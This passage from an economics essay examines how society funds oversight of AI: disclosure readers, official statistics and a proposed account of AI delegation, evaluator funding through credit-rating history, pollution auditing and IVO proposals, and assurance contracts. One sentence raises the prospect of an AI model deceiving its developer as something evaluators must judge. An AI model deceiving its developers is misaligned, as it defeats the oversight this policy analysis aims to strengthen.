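Investors read company reports because their own money is at stake, and those who don't read them still benefit. An index fund investor has probably never opened a filing, but she pays a roughly fair price for her shares because analysts have. Investors also punish a company by selling its shares within minutes of bad news, before any official has acted. By contrast, a borrower gains nothing when a stranger carefully reads her bank's report on its AI system, unless the stranger can get the system changed.

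A share price can combine many judgements because they all concern one quantity, the money shareholders will receive. Suppose a new lending system approves 5,000 more good borrowers, wrongly refuses 200 people in one district, and puts 300 loan officers out of work. A standard could define how to count each of these effects, which would be a great help, but it could not determine how many extra loans make up for one wrongful refusal, because that is a political disagreement that accountants cannot settle.

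Investors also pay for analysis of company reports, with fund managers hiring people to read them and short sellers searching them for lies. Some business customers and insurers have a similar reason to read AI disclosures that bear on profits. The readers of disclosures about effects on society are mostly academics, journalists and campaigners with small budgets, so a legislature that compels disclosure may also have to pay someone to read the reports. Some of the most useful numbers would not be in any company's report. Each bank could report how many people in a town its own system had refused a loan, but someone else would have to find out how many of those people could not get a loan anywhere.

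## Official statistics as a publicly funded way for society to see itself

If three banks in a town each refused 100 residents a loan, the number of people refused could be anywhere from 100 to 300, and some of them may have borrowed from a fourth bank. To find out how many got no loan, someone would have to match the banks' records person by person, and no bank would open its customer files to a rival. Government statistics offices can do this kind of work because they are allowed to hold everyone's records and they publish only the totals.

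### How governments came to measure the economy

Three years into the Great Depression, the American government had figures on steel output and railway freight but no measure of what the whole country produced. According to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP came to be, part 2*, the Federal Trade Commission had published estimates of national income in 1926, but Congress refused to fund the research the following year.

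In 1932 the US Senate asked for new estimates of national income. According to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Senator La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed better information on where to direct it. The Commerce Department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit. His small team reported in January 1934 that national income had fallen by 30% after adjusting for prices. Although private money had helped to develop the method, it was the government that commissioned the estimates.

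War made the figures much more useful. In 1942 Kuznets and his colleague Robert Nathan used them to show that the American military had ordered more than the economy could produce, and planners cut the programme back. In Britain, James Meade and Richard Stone compiled estimates that the Treasury published with the 1941 budget. They arranged the figures as balanced accounts, in which one group's payment is another group's receipt. If tenants report paying £100 million in rent and landlords report receiving £80 million, statisticians know there is a £20 million discrepancy to explain. Stone later led the international work behind the United Nations' System of National Accounts, which first appeared in 1953 and which countries last revised in 2025.

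### More than the sum of company reports

Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100, the miller sells flour to a baker for 150, and the baker sells bread for 250. Their reported sales add up to 500, but the economy has produced bread worth 250. National accountants avoid the double counting by counting each firm's sales minus its purchases from other firms, which gives 100, 50 and 100. The calculation works only if all three define sales and purchases the same way.

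Official statistics also need to cover everyone. The monthly American survey of employers covers about 119,000 businesses and public agencies, as Manning and Mance report in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, and a new business takes at least a year to enter it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore corrects the survey once a year against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. In February 2026 this correction lowered the employment figure for March 2025 by 0.5%. The insurance records are so complete because employers are legally required to file them, whereas answering the monthly survey is voluntary at the federal level.

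Statistics offices promise confidentiality in return for answers. A bank that would never publish its error rate might give it to an office that is forbidden to show it to competitors or plaintiffs. Because of this promise, the public cannot use the statistics to single out a particular bank and needs company-level disclosure for that.

### What a census is worth

Until recently, governments rarely had to justify the cost of collecting statistics. Club Troppo's *Blogging another inquiry* (2019) says that a British parliamentary committee demanded a cost-benefit case for the census in 2001, and that other countries followed.

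| | New Zealand, 2013 | Australia, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one census cycle | NZ$198 million | A$670 million |
| Estimated benefit | Nearly NZ$1 billion over 25 years, after costs | A$800 million a year |
| Headline return per dollar | 5, after subtracting the dollar spent | 6, before subtracting it |

The two returns are almost identical once both include the dollar spent. Bakker estimated the New Zealand return in *Valuing the Census* (2013), written for the country's statistics office. According to SDSN TReNDS's *Valuation of the New Zealand Census* (2018), Bakker assessed 11 uses of the data and discounted future benefits by 8% a year, so a dollar of benefit in the twenty-fifth year counted as 15 cents. The consultancy Lateral Economics made the Australian estimate, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics announced in *Research finds dollar value for the Australian Census* (2019).

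Such estimates depend on what would happen without a census, which nobody has observed. Suppose a health ministry distributes $10 billion a year by population. If old data would send 2% of it to the wrong districts, and each misdirected dollar does 20 cents less good, the census is worth $40 million a year to the ministry. If old data would misdirect only 0.5%, the census is worth $10 million. Lateral Economics acknowledged that the alternative it used was an analytical construct that nobody planned to carry out. The Social Investment Agency's *Valuing the census* (2014) also describes "significant difficulties" in making the New Zealand calculation rigorous.

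Both statistics offices commissioned the studies of their own work, which is another reason for caution. But the New Zealand study also understates the benefits, because it left out many uses that it could not price. The former chief statistician Len Cook argues in *Illuminating the intergenerational value of regular population censuses* (2024) that cost-benefit analysis obscures what population statistics add. The studies make it likely that a census is worth having, but they do not settle how good it should be. Samuelson's condition compares the cost and benefit of the next improvement, whereas the return of six is an average over the whole census.

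### Control, targets and omissions

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments make people and land legible mainly to tax, conscript and manage them. In his best-known example, German foresters who wanted countable timber replaced mixed woods with rows of spruce. The spruce grew well for one generation and badly in the next, because the foresters had ignored everything in the forest except timber.

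Publishing only totals does not fully protect against such uses. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, which helped the Army remove them from the West Coast. Scott's objection applies less to statistics about AI, which would mostly describe organisations, but it applies fully to the matched loan records that would answer the question about the town.

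Statistics can also become less reliable when officials use them to reward or punish. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Members of the euro were supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national output, and in October 2009 a new Greek government revised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5%. If a regulator fined banks for loan decisions that no human had approved, banks could hire someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

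National accounts also leave out whatever is hard to price. Kuznets omitted unpaid housework because he had no reliable way to value it, and he warned that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare. For the same reason, the accounts omit the oversight that employees provide in the course of their work. When a bank replaces its loan officers with AI, the accounts record lower costs and perhaps higher output, but not the drop in the number of people who could notice a fraud.

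### How the capacity decays

Answering a government survey is a small voluntary contribution to a public good. It takes a household's time, and households that refuse have the same access to the unemployment rate as those that answer. Fewer people now answer these surveys.

| Survey | Earlier response | Low point | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 87% (2015) | 64% (November 2025) | – |
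| US employers | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) | – |
| UK Labour Force Survey | 39% (2019) | 12.7% (July–September 2023) | 19.6% (October–December 2024) |

Most of the American figures come from *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Free-riding may not be the main reason people don't answer surveys. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* lists privacy concerns and the growing difficulty of reaching people.

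Fewer answers make a survey less precise. The US Current Population Survey tries to interview 60,000 eligible households a month, the same number as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61% since then. In its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, and that a net change of fewer than 50 answers could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Officials now need two months of data to detect a change of 0.18 percentage points, which they could once detect in one.

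Bias can be worse than imprecision because a larger sample does not remove it. The bias from nonresponse equals the share of people who do not answer multiplied by how much they differ from those who do. Suppose 75% of respondents have jobs and 76% of nonrespondents do. The survey then understates employment by 0.31 points at a response rate of 69%, and by 0.87 points at 12.7%. Statisticians adjust for known differences, such as age, but cannot adjust for differences they have not noticed.

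Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* concludes that falling response has probably not biased the main American statistics, and mentions an estimate that bias may not appear until response drops below 30%. The studies of the unemployment rate that GAO reviewed stop in 2021. Response to Britain's Labour Force Survey fell far below 30%, and in 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) temporarily suspended estimates based on it. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, matched the survey to tax records and found that the published employment rate for early 2024 may have been 0.8 percentage points too low. This is early research, and the adjustment makes little difference for 2025.

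Repairs to the survey also created confusion, because as the ONS reached more people, the added responses looked like growth in employment. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. A month later the MP Chris Curtis complained in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that unemployment had officially fallen to 4.6% while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits had risen. The ONS had hoped to switch to a replacement survey in November 2026, but Uhlig's *ONS pushes Transformed Labour Force Survey transition to 2027* gives a new deadline of December 2027.

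The ONS's problems went beyond money. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) summarises a committee's finding that a toxic culture had pervaded the senior levels of the ONS, and that its board and the Cabinet Office had failed to act. The National Statistician and the board's chair stepped down during the inquiry. In November 2026 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, accepted the committee's findings in full.

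In the United States the damage came partly from the government itself. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after a weak jobs report that sharply lowered the figures for the two previous months. He accused her of manipulating the report but offered no evidence. Revisions are a normal result of late survey responses and better records. For example, BLS first estimated that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

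A 43-day government shutdown stopped interviewers from collecting household data for October 2025, so that month has no unemployment rate, the first such gap in the history of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that more than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after years of inadequate funding under both parties. The administration had also abolished committees of outside experts who advised on the data.

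Private economists welcomed Brett Matsumoto, the career BLS economist whom the Senate confirmed as McEntarfer's successor in August 2026. The agency has kept publishing unwelcome figures, including large downward revisions on the day of his confirmation, and nobody has found evidence of manipulation. But statistics are useful only to people who believe them, and McEntarfer's public dismissal gives people a reason to question later figures. Tax funding solves the free-rider problem for statistics, but it also makes them depend on politicians whom the figures may embarrass.

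Repairing official statistics would take modest sums. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that testing and introducing an online version of the household survey would cost about $60 million a year, less than 20 cents per American.

### What is measured about AI

The same report suggests that the household survey could eventually help identify how AI is affecting the labour force. For now, official statistics mostly count the businesses that use AI. In 2025 the European Union's statistics office put the share at 20% of firms with at least ten employees, and the ONS put it at 23% of British businesses. The US Census Bureau's figure jumped from about 10% to about 17% late that year, when the bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, not just in producing goods or services. In all these figures, a bakery that drafts its menu with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that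 lets AI decide every loan.

Job losses from AI are harder to count because the count depends on employers saying what caused them. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs, hiring and unfilled posts to the Labor Department every quarter. New York had already added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, and by early 2026 journalists had found no company that answered yes. Yet the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers had publicly blamed on AI. Employers may blame AI in public to please investors but avoid doing so on a government form because it could bring unwelcome attention. A legal duty to answer would not remove either motive, and many employers may not know how many people they would have hired without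 AI.

Incident databases record harm, but they rely heavily on news reports, so a town that loses its newspaper may appear to have fewer incidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The rise could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Nobody knows the total number of decisions made with AI, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

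AI companies hold much better records of use. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. In September 2025 the company reported that businesses using Claude through its programming interface handed over a task in 77% of sampled uses, compared with about half in its chat app. The index measures delegation far more closely than a yes-or-no survey question does. But it covers only one company's customers, and that company chooses the categories and could stop publishing at any time. The conversations also don't show whether anyone checked the result before acting on it.

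### A proposal for a national account of delegation

No country publishes an account of how much authority its institutions have handed to AI. Such an account would include two of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues wanted, one on corporate decisions and one on unsupervised spending. No statistics office has tested the fuller design proposed below.

| Entry | What the office would record | Where the records are |
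|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Number and money value, by kind: loans, benefits, hiring, purchases | Organisations that use AI |
| Authority | Whether AI advises, acts after approval or acts alone | Organisations that use AI |
| Checking | Time per approval; share of AI decisions that people reverse; share of planted errors they catch | Approval logs and tests |
| Correction | Complaints, confirmed faults and days until repair | Organisations, regulators and courts |
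| Shared dependence | Share of each kind of decision that relies on the same model | Developers and users |
| Ability to resume | Work that staff could still do if the AI were switched off | Periodic drills |

The entries on checking are needed because officials can approve a recommendation with little scrutiny. If officials approved 10,000 AI recommendations a month at six seconds each, a survey that counted only approvals would show human control over every case, even though officials had spent less than 17 hours in total checking them.

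Two techniques from national accounting would help. An agent that receives a task may pass parts of it to five others, so the office should count the authority once, when a person first delegates it, just as it counts wheat only once when the wheat is made into bread. The office could also compare both sides of each transaction. If lenders reported a million AI decisions while developers' records implied five million, it could investigate the discrepancy. This check would fail for organisations that run downloaded models on their own computers.

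The office should not combine the entries into one headline number, because a single figure would quickly become a target. It would also need legal power to collect the records, and a budget and leadership that the government of the day could not easily remove.

Mortgages would be a good place for the United States to start. Most American lenders already have to report each application and its outcome, along with any automated underwriting system they used to evaluate it. Regulators could also require them to report whether a person reviewed the decision and for how long. However, the reports do not identify applicants well enough for an office to follow one person from bank to bank, so they still could not show how many people in a town had failed to get a mortgage anywhere.

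## Taxes, levies and who pays the evaluators

Someone would have to pay staff to collect and check reports on how lenders use AI, and each lender would prefer the others to pay. The usual remedy for free-riding is to make payment compulsory. A government can fund the work through general taxes, as it does for a census, or through a levy on the industry that creates the risk. It still has to decide how much oversight to fund, and prevent the overseer from favoring whoever pays or appoints it.

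### How much to buy

Samuelson worried that firms would understate the value of monitoring to keep their bills down. If every firm pays the same regardless of the value it reports, those with the most to gain will exaggerate instead. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that removes both incentives to misreport.

Suppose an audit programme costs 90, and three banks would split the cost equally. The programme is worth 70 to bank A, 25 to B and 10 to C, so after paying 30 each, A gains 40, B loses 5 and C loses 20. It goes ahead because the banks gain 15 overall. Under Clarke's tax, any bank whose reported gain or loss changes the decision pays the net loss that the change causes the others. Here A pays a tax of 25, because B and C would lose 25 between them and would have stopped the programme without A. C could stop it by claiming a loss of 60, but would then owe 35, the net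 gain A and B would miss out on, to avoid a real loss of 20.

A bank acting alone therefore does best by reporting honestly, but B and C can collude. If each claims it would lose 45, either claim alone would stop the programme, so neither bank changes the decision and neither owes anything. Banks in the same industry could easily arrange this. In practice, legislatures set budgets through political bargaining and rough estimates.

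A rough estimate may be good enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the best monitoring programme had three steps and a net benefit of 2,000. A programme with one step would have a net benefit of 1,500, and one with five steps 1,375. The firms would be better off with no programme only if the legislature bought eight or more steps.

### How free-riding changed credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909. Moody's started charging the issuers of corporate bonds for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

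One common explanation for why credit rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Suppose a rating costs $10,000 to produce and 200 investors would each pay $100 for it. If every subscriber gives copies to three others, only 50 investors pay, and the agency collects $5,000. But a company that borrows $50 million and saves 0.1 percentage points of interest because of its rating gains $50,000 a year, so it will pay the $10,000 and let everyone see the result. Charging the issuer solves the free-rider problem, but the issuer wants a high rating more than an accurate one and can switch to another agency.

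The economist Lawrence White listed rival explanations for why rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). The Penn Central railway's bankruptcy in 1970 alarmed investors, so issuers became keener to reassure them. Regulators also used ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold, so issuers needed a rating to sell to banks. S&P kept charging investors for four years after Moody's stopped, so copying was probably not an immediate threat to its business. Whichever explanation is right, the agencies have the same conflict of interest because they are paid by the issuers they rate.

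*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark because Moody's began charging bond issuers before S&P did. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

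Higher ratings may still be informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, perhaps because they could afford more analysts.

The record is much worse for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on them in layers. The bottom layers take the first losses, so the top layer can earn the highest rating, AAA, even when the pooled debt is risky. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the rating agency's own model. On average, the AAA layer was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA layer, the agency raised it from 42.6% of the CDO to 69.4%.

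CDOs with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA layers would have been rated BBB on average. Their comparison cannot prove that fees caused the adjustments, but neither the managers' experience nor features such as insurance explained them.

A bank that disliked the rating it was going to get could pay a small fee to cancel and try another agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis* offers suggestive evidence that banks did this, since layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those with one rating, which suggests that the agencies also relaxed their standards to match each other. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the US Justice Department and several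 states over its ratings, without admitting it had broken the law.

A handful of banks arranged most CDOs, so a rating agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of business. Evaluators of advanced AI have even fewer potential customers.

Returning to investor payment would bring back free-riding. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows that investor payment is efficient if investors can overcome this problem, but otherwise produces too little information. Investors are not neutral either, since a fund that owns a bond would rather not see it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports evidence that investor-paid ratings lean towards clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

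### Separating payment from choice

Another approach lets the examined party pay for the evaluation but not choose the evaluator. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year trial of a different system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

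Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors reported much more truthfully under the new system, and the plants responded by polluting less. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It also dealt with emissions, which a second inspector can measure again, whereas two competent evaluators might disagree about whether an AI model is likely to deceive its developer.

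*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on existing institutions for ways to fund AI evaluation. The table includes three of its examples, along with American nuclear inspection.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB inspections of company auditors | Listed companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory fee | The PCAOB, which uses its own inspectors | The audit firm and the SEC; the public sees part |
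| US nuclear inspections | Plant operators, through hourly and annual fees | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The operator and the public, except for sensitive security details |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | The institute's own research and review committees | Everyone |
| "Skilled person" reviews by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm under review | The FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval | The FCA and the firm, but usually not the public |

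The PCAOB's fee pays for checks on auditors but does not replace the issuer-pays market, in which each company chooses and pays the auditor who examines its accounts. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, and companies that refuse to pay the fee face legal action. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret from the public if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

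Nuclear operators cannot choose a more lenient inspector, and they would break the law by withholding payment. Their fees go to the Treasury, and Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, so an inspector's job does not depend on pleasing operators. Operators still have reason to lobby Congress for fewer inspections, because they pay for them by the hour.

The Health Effects Institute is funded by the US government and carmakers, who often want different answers. Industry had disputed two large studies linking fine particles to early deaths, but the institute reanalysed them and in 2000 broadly confirmed their findings. Carmakers could not easily dismiss an institute they had helped to fund. This balance has no obvious equivalent in AI when a government wants its national companies to beat foreign rivals, because both funders may then want the same answers.

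Skilled-person reviews are useful when a regulator suspects a problem but lacks the expertise to investigate it. They would suit a bank whose lending system had drawn unusually many complaints, but other banks using the same system would learn little if the report stayed private.

Assigning examiners is politically difficult even after a disaster. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to stop issuers of structured products such as CDOs from choosing who gave the initial rating, unless the SEC found a better alternative (U.S. Code, 2010). Orrick, a law firm, reports that in December 2012 the SEC described three options and recommended a roundtable on them. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013, but no assignment system followed.

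### Proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, which AI companies would fund through an opt-in fee. Because the body would choose the auditor, companies could not shop for a lenient one. But unlike a levy, the fee is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad audit can stay out. The fee could still work if companies needed an audit to get something valuable, such as a government contract.

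Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund to pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and review the quality of their work. A separately governed administrator would collect fees in advance, choose the IVO for each assessment, and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the IVO concludes.

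IVOs would submit bids, and the administrator would compare prices only among those that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not propose one itself. An IVO could not sell a company it evaluates advice on fixing its faults. Evidence from India suggests this ban is worthwhile, since rating agencies there rated companies that bought other services from them 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did.

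The fund would also set money aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. It would do the same for shared methods, which a company buying its own audit has little reason to fund. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would regulators and courts when a fault needed correcting. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. If a company withheld information, the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient.

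All four of the paper's authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in more spending on evaluation. They acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions do not exist yet, and they do not estimate what the fund would cost.

American laws are much less ambitious. The table gives the main measures as of October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must anyone undergo an evaluation? | Who approves evaluators |
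|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | No; a pilot with up to five IVOs | The consumer protection department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | No | The attorney general |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large developers, every six months | The Commerce Department |

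The survey mentions no pooled fund or neutral assignment of evaluators in any of these measures. Illinois has made the evaluation compulsory, but even a financially independent auditor may want the company to hire it again the following year. The Illinois law and the federal bill, like California's SB 53, also concentrate on catastrophic risks.

California and Connecticut are closer to the voluntary model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, wants governments to set standards and licensed organisations to compete for AI companies' business. A company that passed would gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Connecticut similarly lets verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This reward gives companies a private reason to pay, but it also makes a lenient verdict more valuable. Even so, Fathom's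 *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports panellists' view that industry demand is not yet strong enough, as the theory of undersupply would predict.

### Capture, fees and jurisdictions

A clearinghouse that assigns every audit would be a tempting target, because a developer that could influence its appointments would not need to influence each auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) examines a similar worry about FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers and a model for recent AI proposals. Public representatives must outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, yet critics fear that the public members' conflicts of interest will gradually shift the board's priorities. The article recommends that no AI company's money fund the process that defines what "safe"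 and "tested" mean, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

Assigning auditors neutrally also does little good if they have to answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

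A flat fee would burden small developers most, just as the fixed cost of securities filings burdens small companies most. A fee based on revenue would be fairer, but it could make the fund depend on one company. Suppose a fund charges 0.1% of annual revenue to four developers with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. It would collect $100 million a year, $60 million of it from the largest developer. If that developer could threaten to leave or withhold payment, the fund would be nearly as dependent as an evaluator with one big client. Kalkar and colleagues recommend advance payment and a reserve, which would weaken that threat.

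Government supervision also has risks. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight because, it says, recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president who could direct it might influence which auditor examined a favoured company. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. A body outside the government would still need Congress to compel payment, and Congress could later reverse that decision. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not become law.

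Secrecy can make political influence hard to detect. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the White House's framework for evaluating leading models does not disclose the criteria, the companies covered or the "trusted partners" involved. If the public cannot see who assigned an evaluator or why, it has little reason to trust the assignment.

Developers may also look for the most lenient jurisdiction. A rule that covers every company selling in a state, wherever the company is based, removes most of the gain from moving headquarters, but a small state that enforces such a rule may lose access to new models. If states accepted one another's licences, evaluators could also seek out the most lenient state, which would attract the weakest applicants. A federal law could prevent this, but would also prevent states from setting stricter requirements.

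Countries also have reason to free-ride, because Canada, for example, can use published American test results without paying for the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, so some may pay to run their own tests. This would duplicate work but also give outsiders a way to notice if the American evaluators became too lenient.

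## Assurance contracts, quadratic funding and other voluntary mechanisms

No authority can make every country that uses an AI test help pay for it, but better rules for voluntary giving may still help. Economists have designed rules under which even a selfish player, who would keep all her tokens in the standard public goods game, would want to give.

### Pledges that count only if enough people make them

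Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, describes a plain that will flood unless its residents build a dike six feet high. Some residents may free-ride, staying at home because they expect the rest to build the dike without them, but others may stay at home because they expect too few people to turn up, in which case their work would be wasted.

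An assurance contract addresses people's fear that their contributions will be wasted. People make pledges, and the organiser collects the money only if the pledges reach a threshold. Many crowdfunding websites work this way. If the threshold requires everyone to pledge, the contract also prevents free-riding, because the good isn't provided if anyone declines. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, showed that private contributions with refunds can pay for a public good efficiently when people know how much each of them values it.

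A plain assurance contract can fail because it has a second equilibrium, in which nobody pledges. A resident who expects the contract to fail gains nothing by pledging, so she won't bother if pledging takes any trouble. If her neighbours reason the same way, the contract fails because people expected it to. In a group of 25 where everyone is needed and pledging takes no trouble, the dike gets built in only one of the more than 33 million combinations of choices that no single person has reason to change.

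Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays a bonus to those who pledged if the contract fails. Suppose a report costs 100 and ten people value it at 15 each. The organiser asks each person to pledge 10. If anyone declines, those who pledged get their money back plus a bonus of 1.

| What the other nine do | Her gain if she pledges | Her gain if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | 5 | 0 |
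| At least one declines | 1 | 0 |

Pledging is better in both rows, so she doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Everyone pledges, and the organiser never pays a bonus. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in a similar way, since depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it.

The trick depends on needing all ten people. Suppose the organiser needs only eight and asks for 12.50 from each person who pledges.

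| How many of the other nine pledge | Her gain if she pledges | Her gain if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly seven | 2.50 | 0 |
| Eight or nine | 2.50 | 15 |

She now does best by declining if eight others will pledge. The report can still go ahead with eight people paying and two free riding, but there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and everyone would rather be one of the two. If they cannot agree and each decides at random, nobody gains by changing their odds when everyone has a 63% chance of pledging. The contract then succeeds only about 21% of the time. Without the bonus, each person has a 43% chance of pledging and the contract succeeds about 2% of the time, so the bonus helps a great deal but no longer solves the problem.

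Requiring everyone to pledge lets one person who thinks the report is worthless stop it. The organiser also has to know roughly what people would pay. Refund bonuses challenge only half of Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralised pricing system can find the right amount of a public good, though Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents them as a challenge to it. Tabarrok's original paper deals with getting people to pay, and covers only goods whose efficient size an organiser can work out in advance.

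Suppose, as in his model, that each person's value for a good is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and only she knows it. A profit-maximising organiser sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract fails half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. With 100 people, who together value the good at about $50, the organiser can expect to keep about $2 after paying bonuses. With 10,000 people, the good is worth about $5,000, but the organiser can expect to keep only about $20. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* therefore argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money unless the organiser can find many people who value the good above some known minimum. AI that predicts people's preferences well might make such people easier to find.

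### Experiments with refund bonuses

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested refund bonuses under less favourable conditions than in the ten-person example. Students in groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. Each student knew only her own value, but could pledge as often as she liked and watch the total grow. Some projects offered no bonus, some offered 20% of a student's pledges, and some offered 20% only on pledges made in the first minute.

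| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a campaign failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses paid per campaign | – | 21 | 13 |
| Fundraiser's average surplus if the project really cost 250 | 25 | 17 | 32 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, with no statistically significant difference between them, but the early bonus cost much less. When all pledges earned a bonus, students often waited until the last seconds and then misjudged what the others would do. With the early bonus, the total rose sooner, and students kept giving after the bonus expired. When the early bonus was only 10%, 49% of campaigns succeeded, little better than with no bonus.

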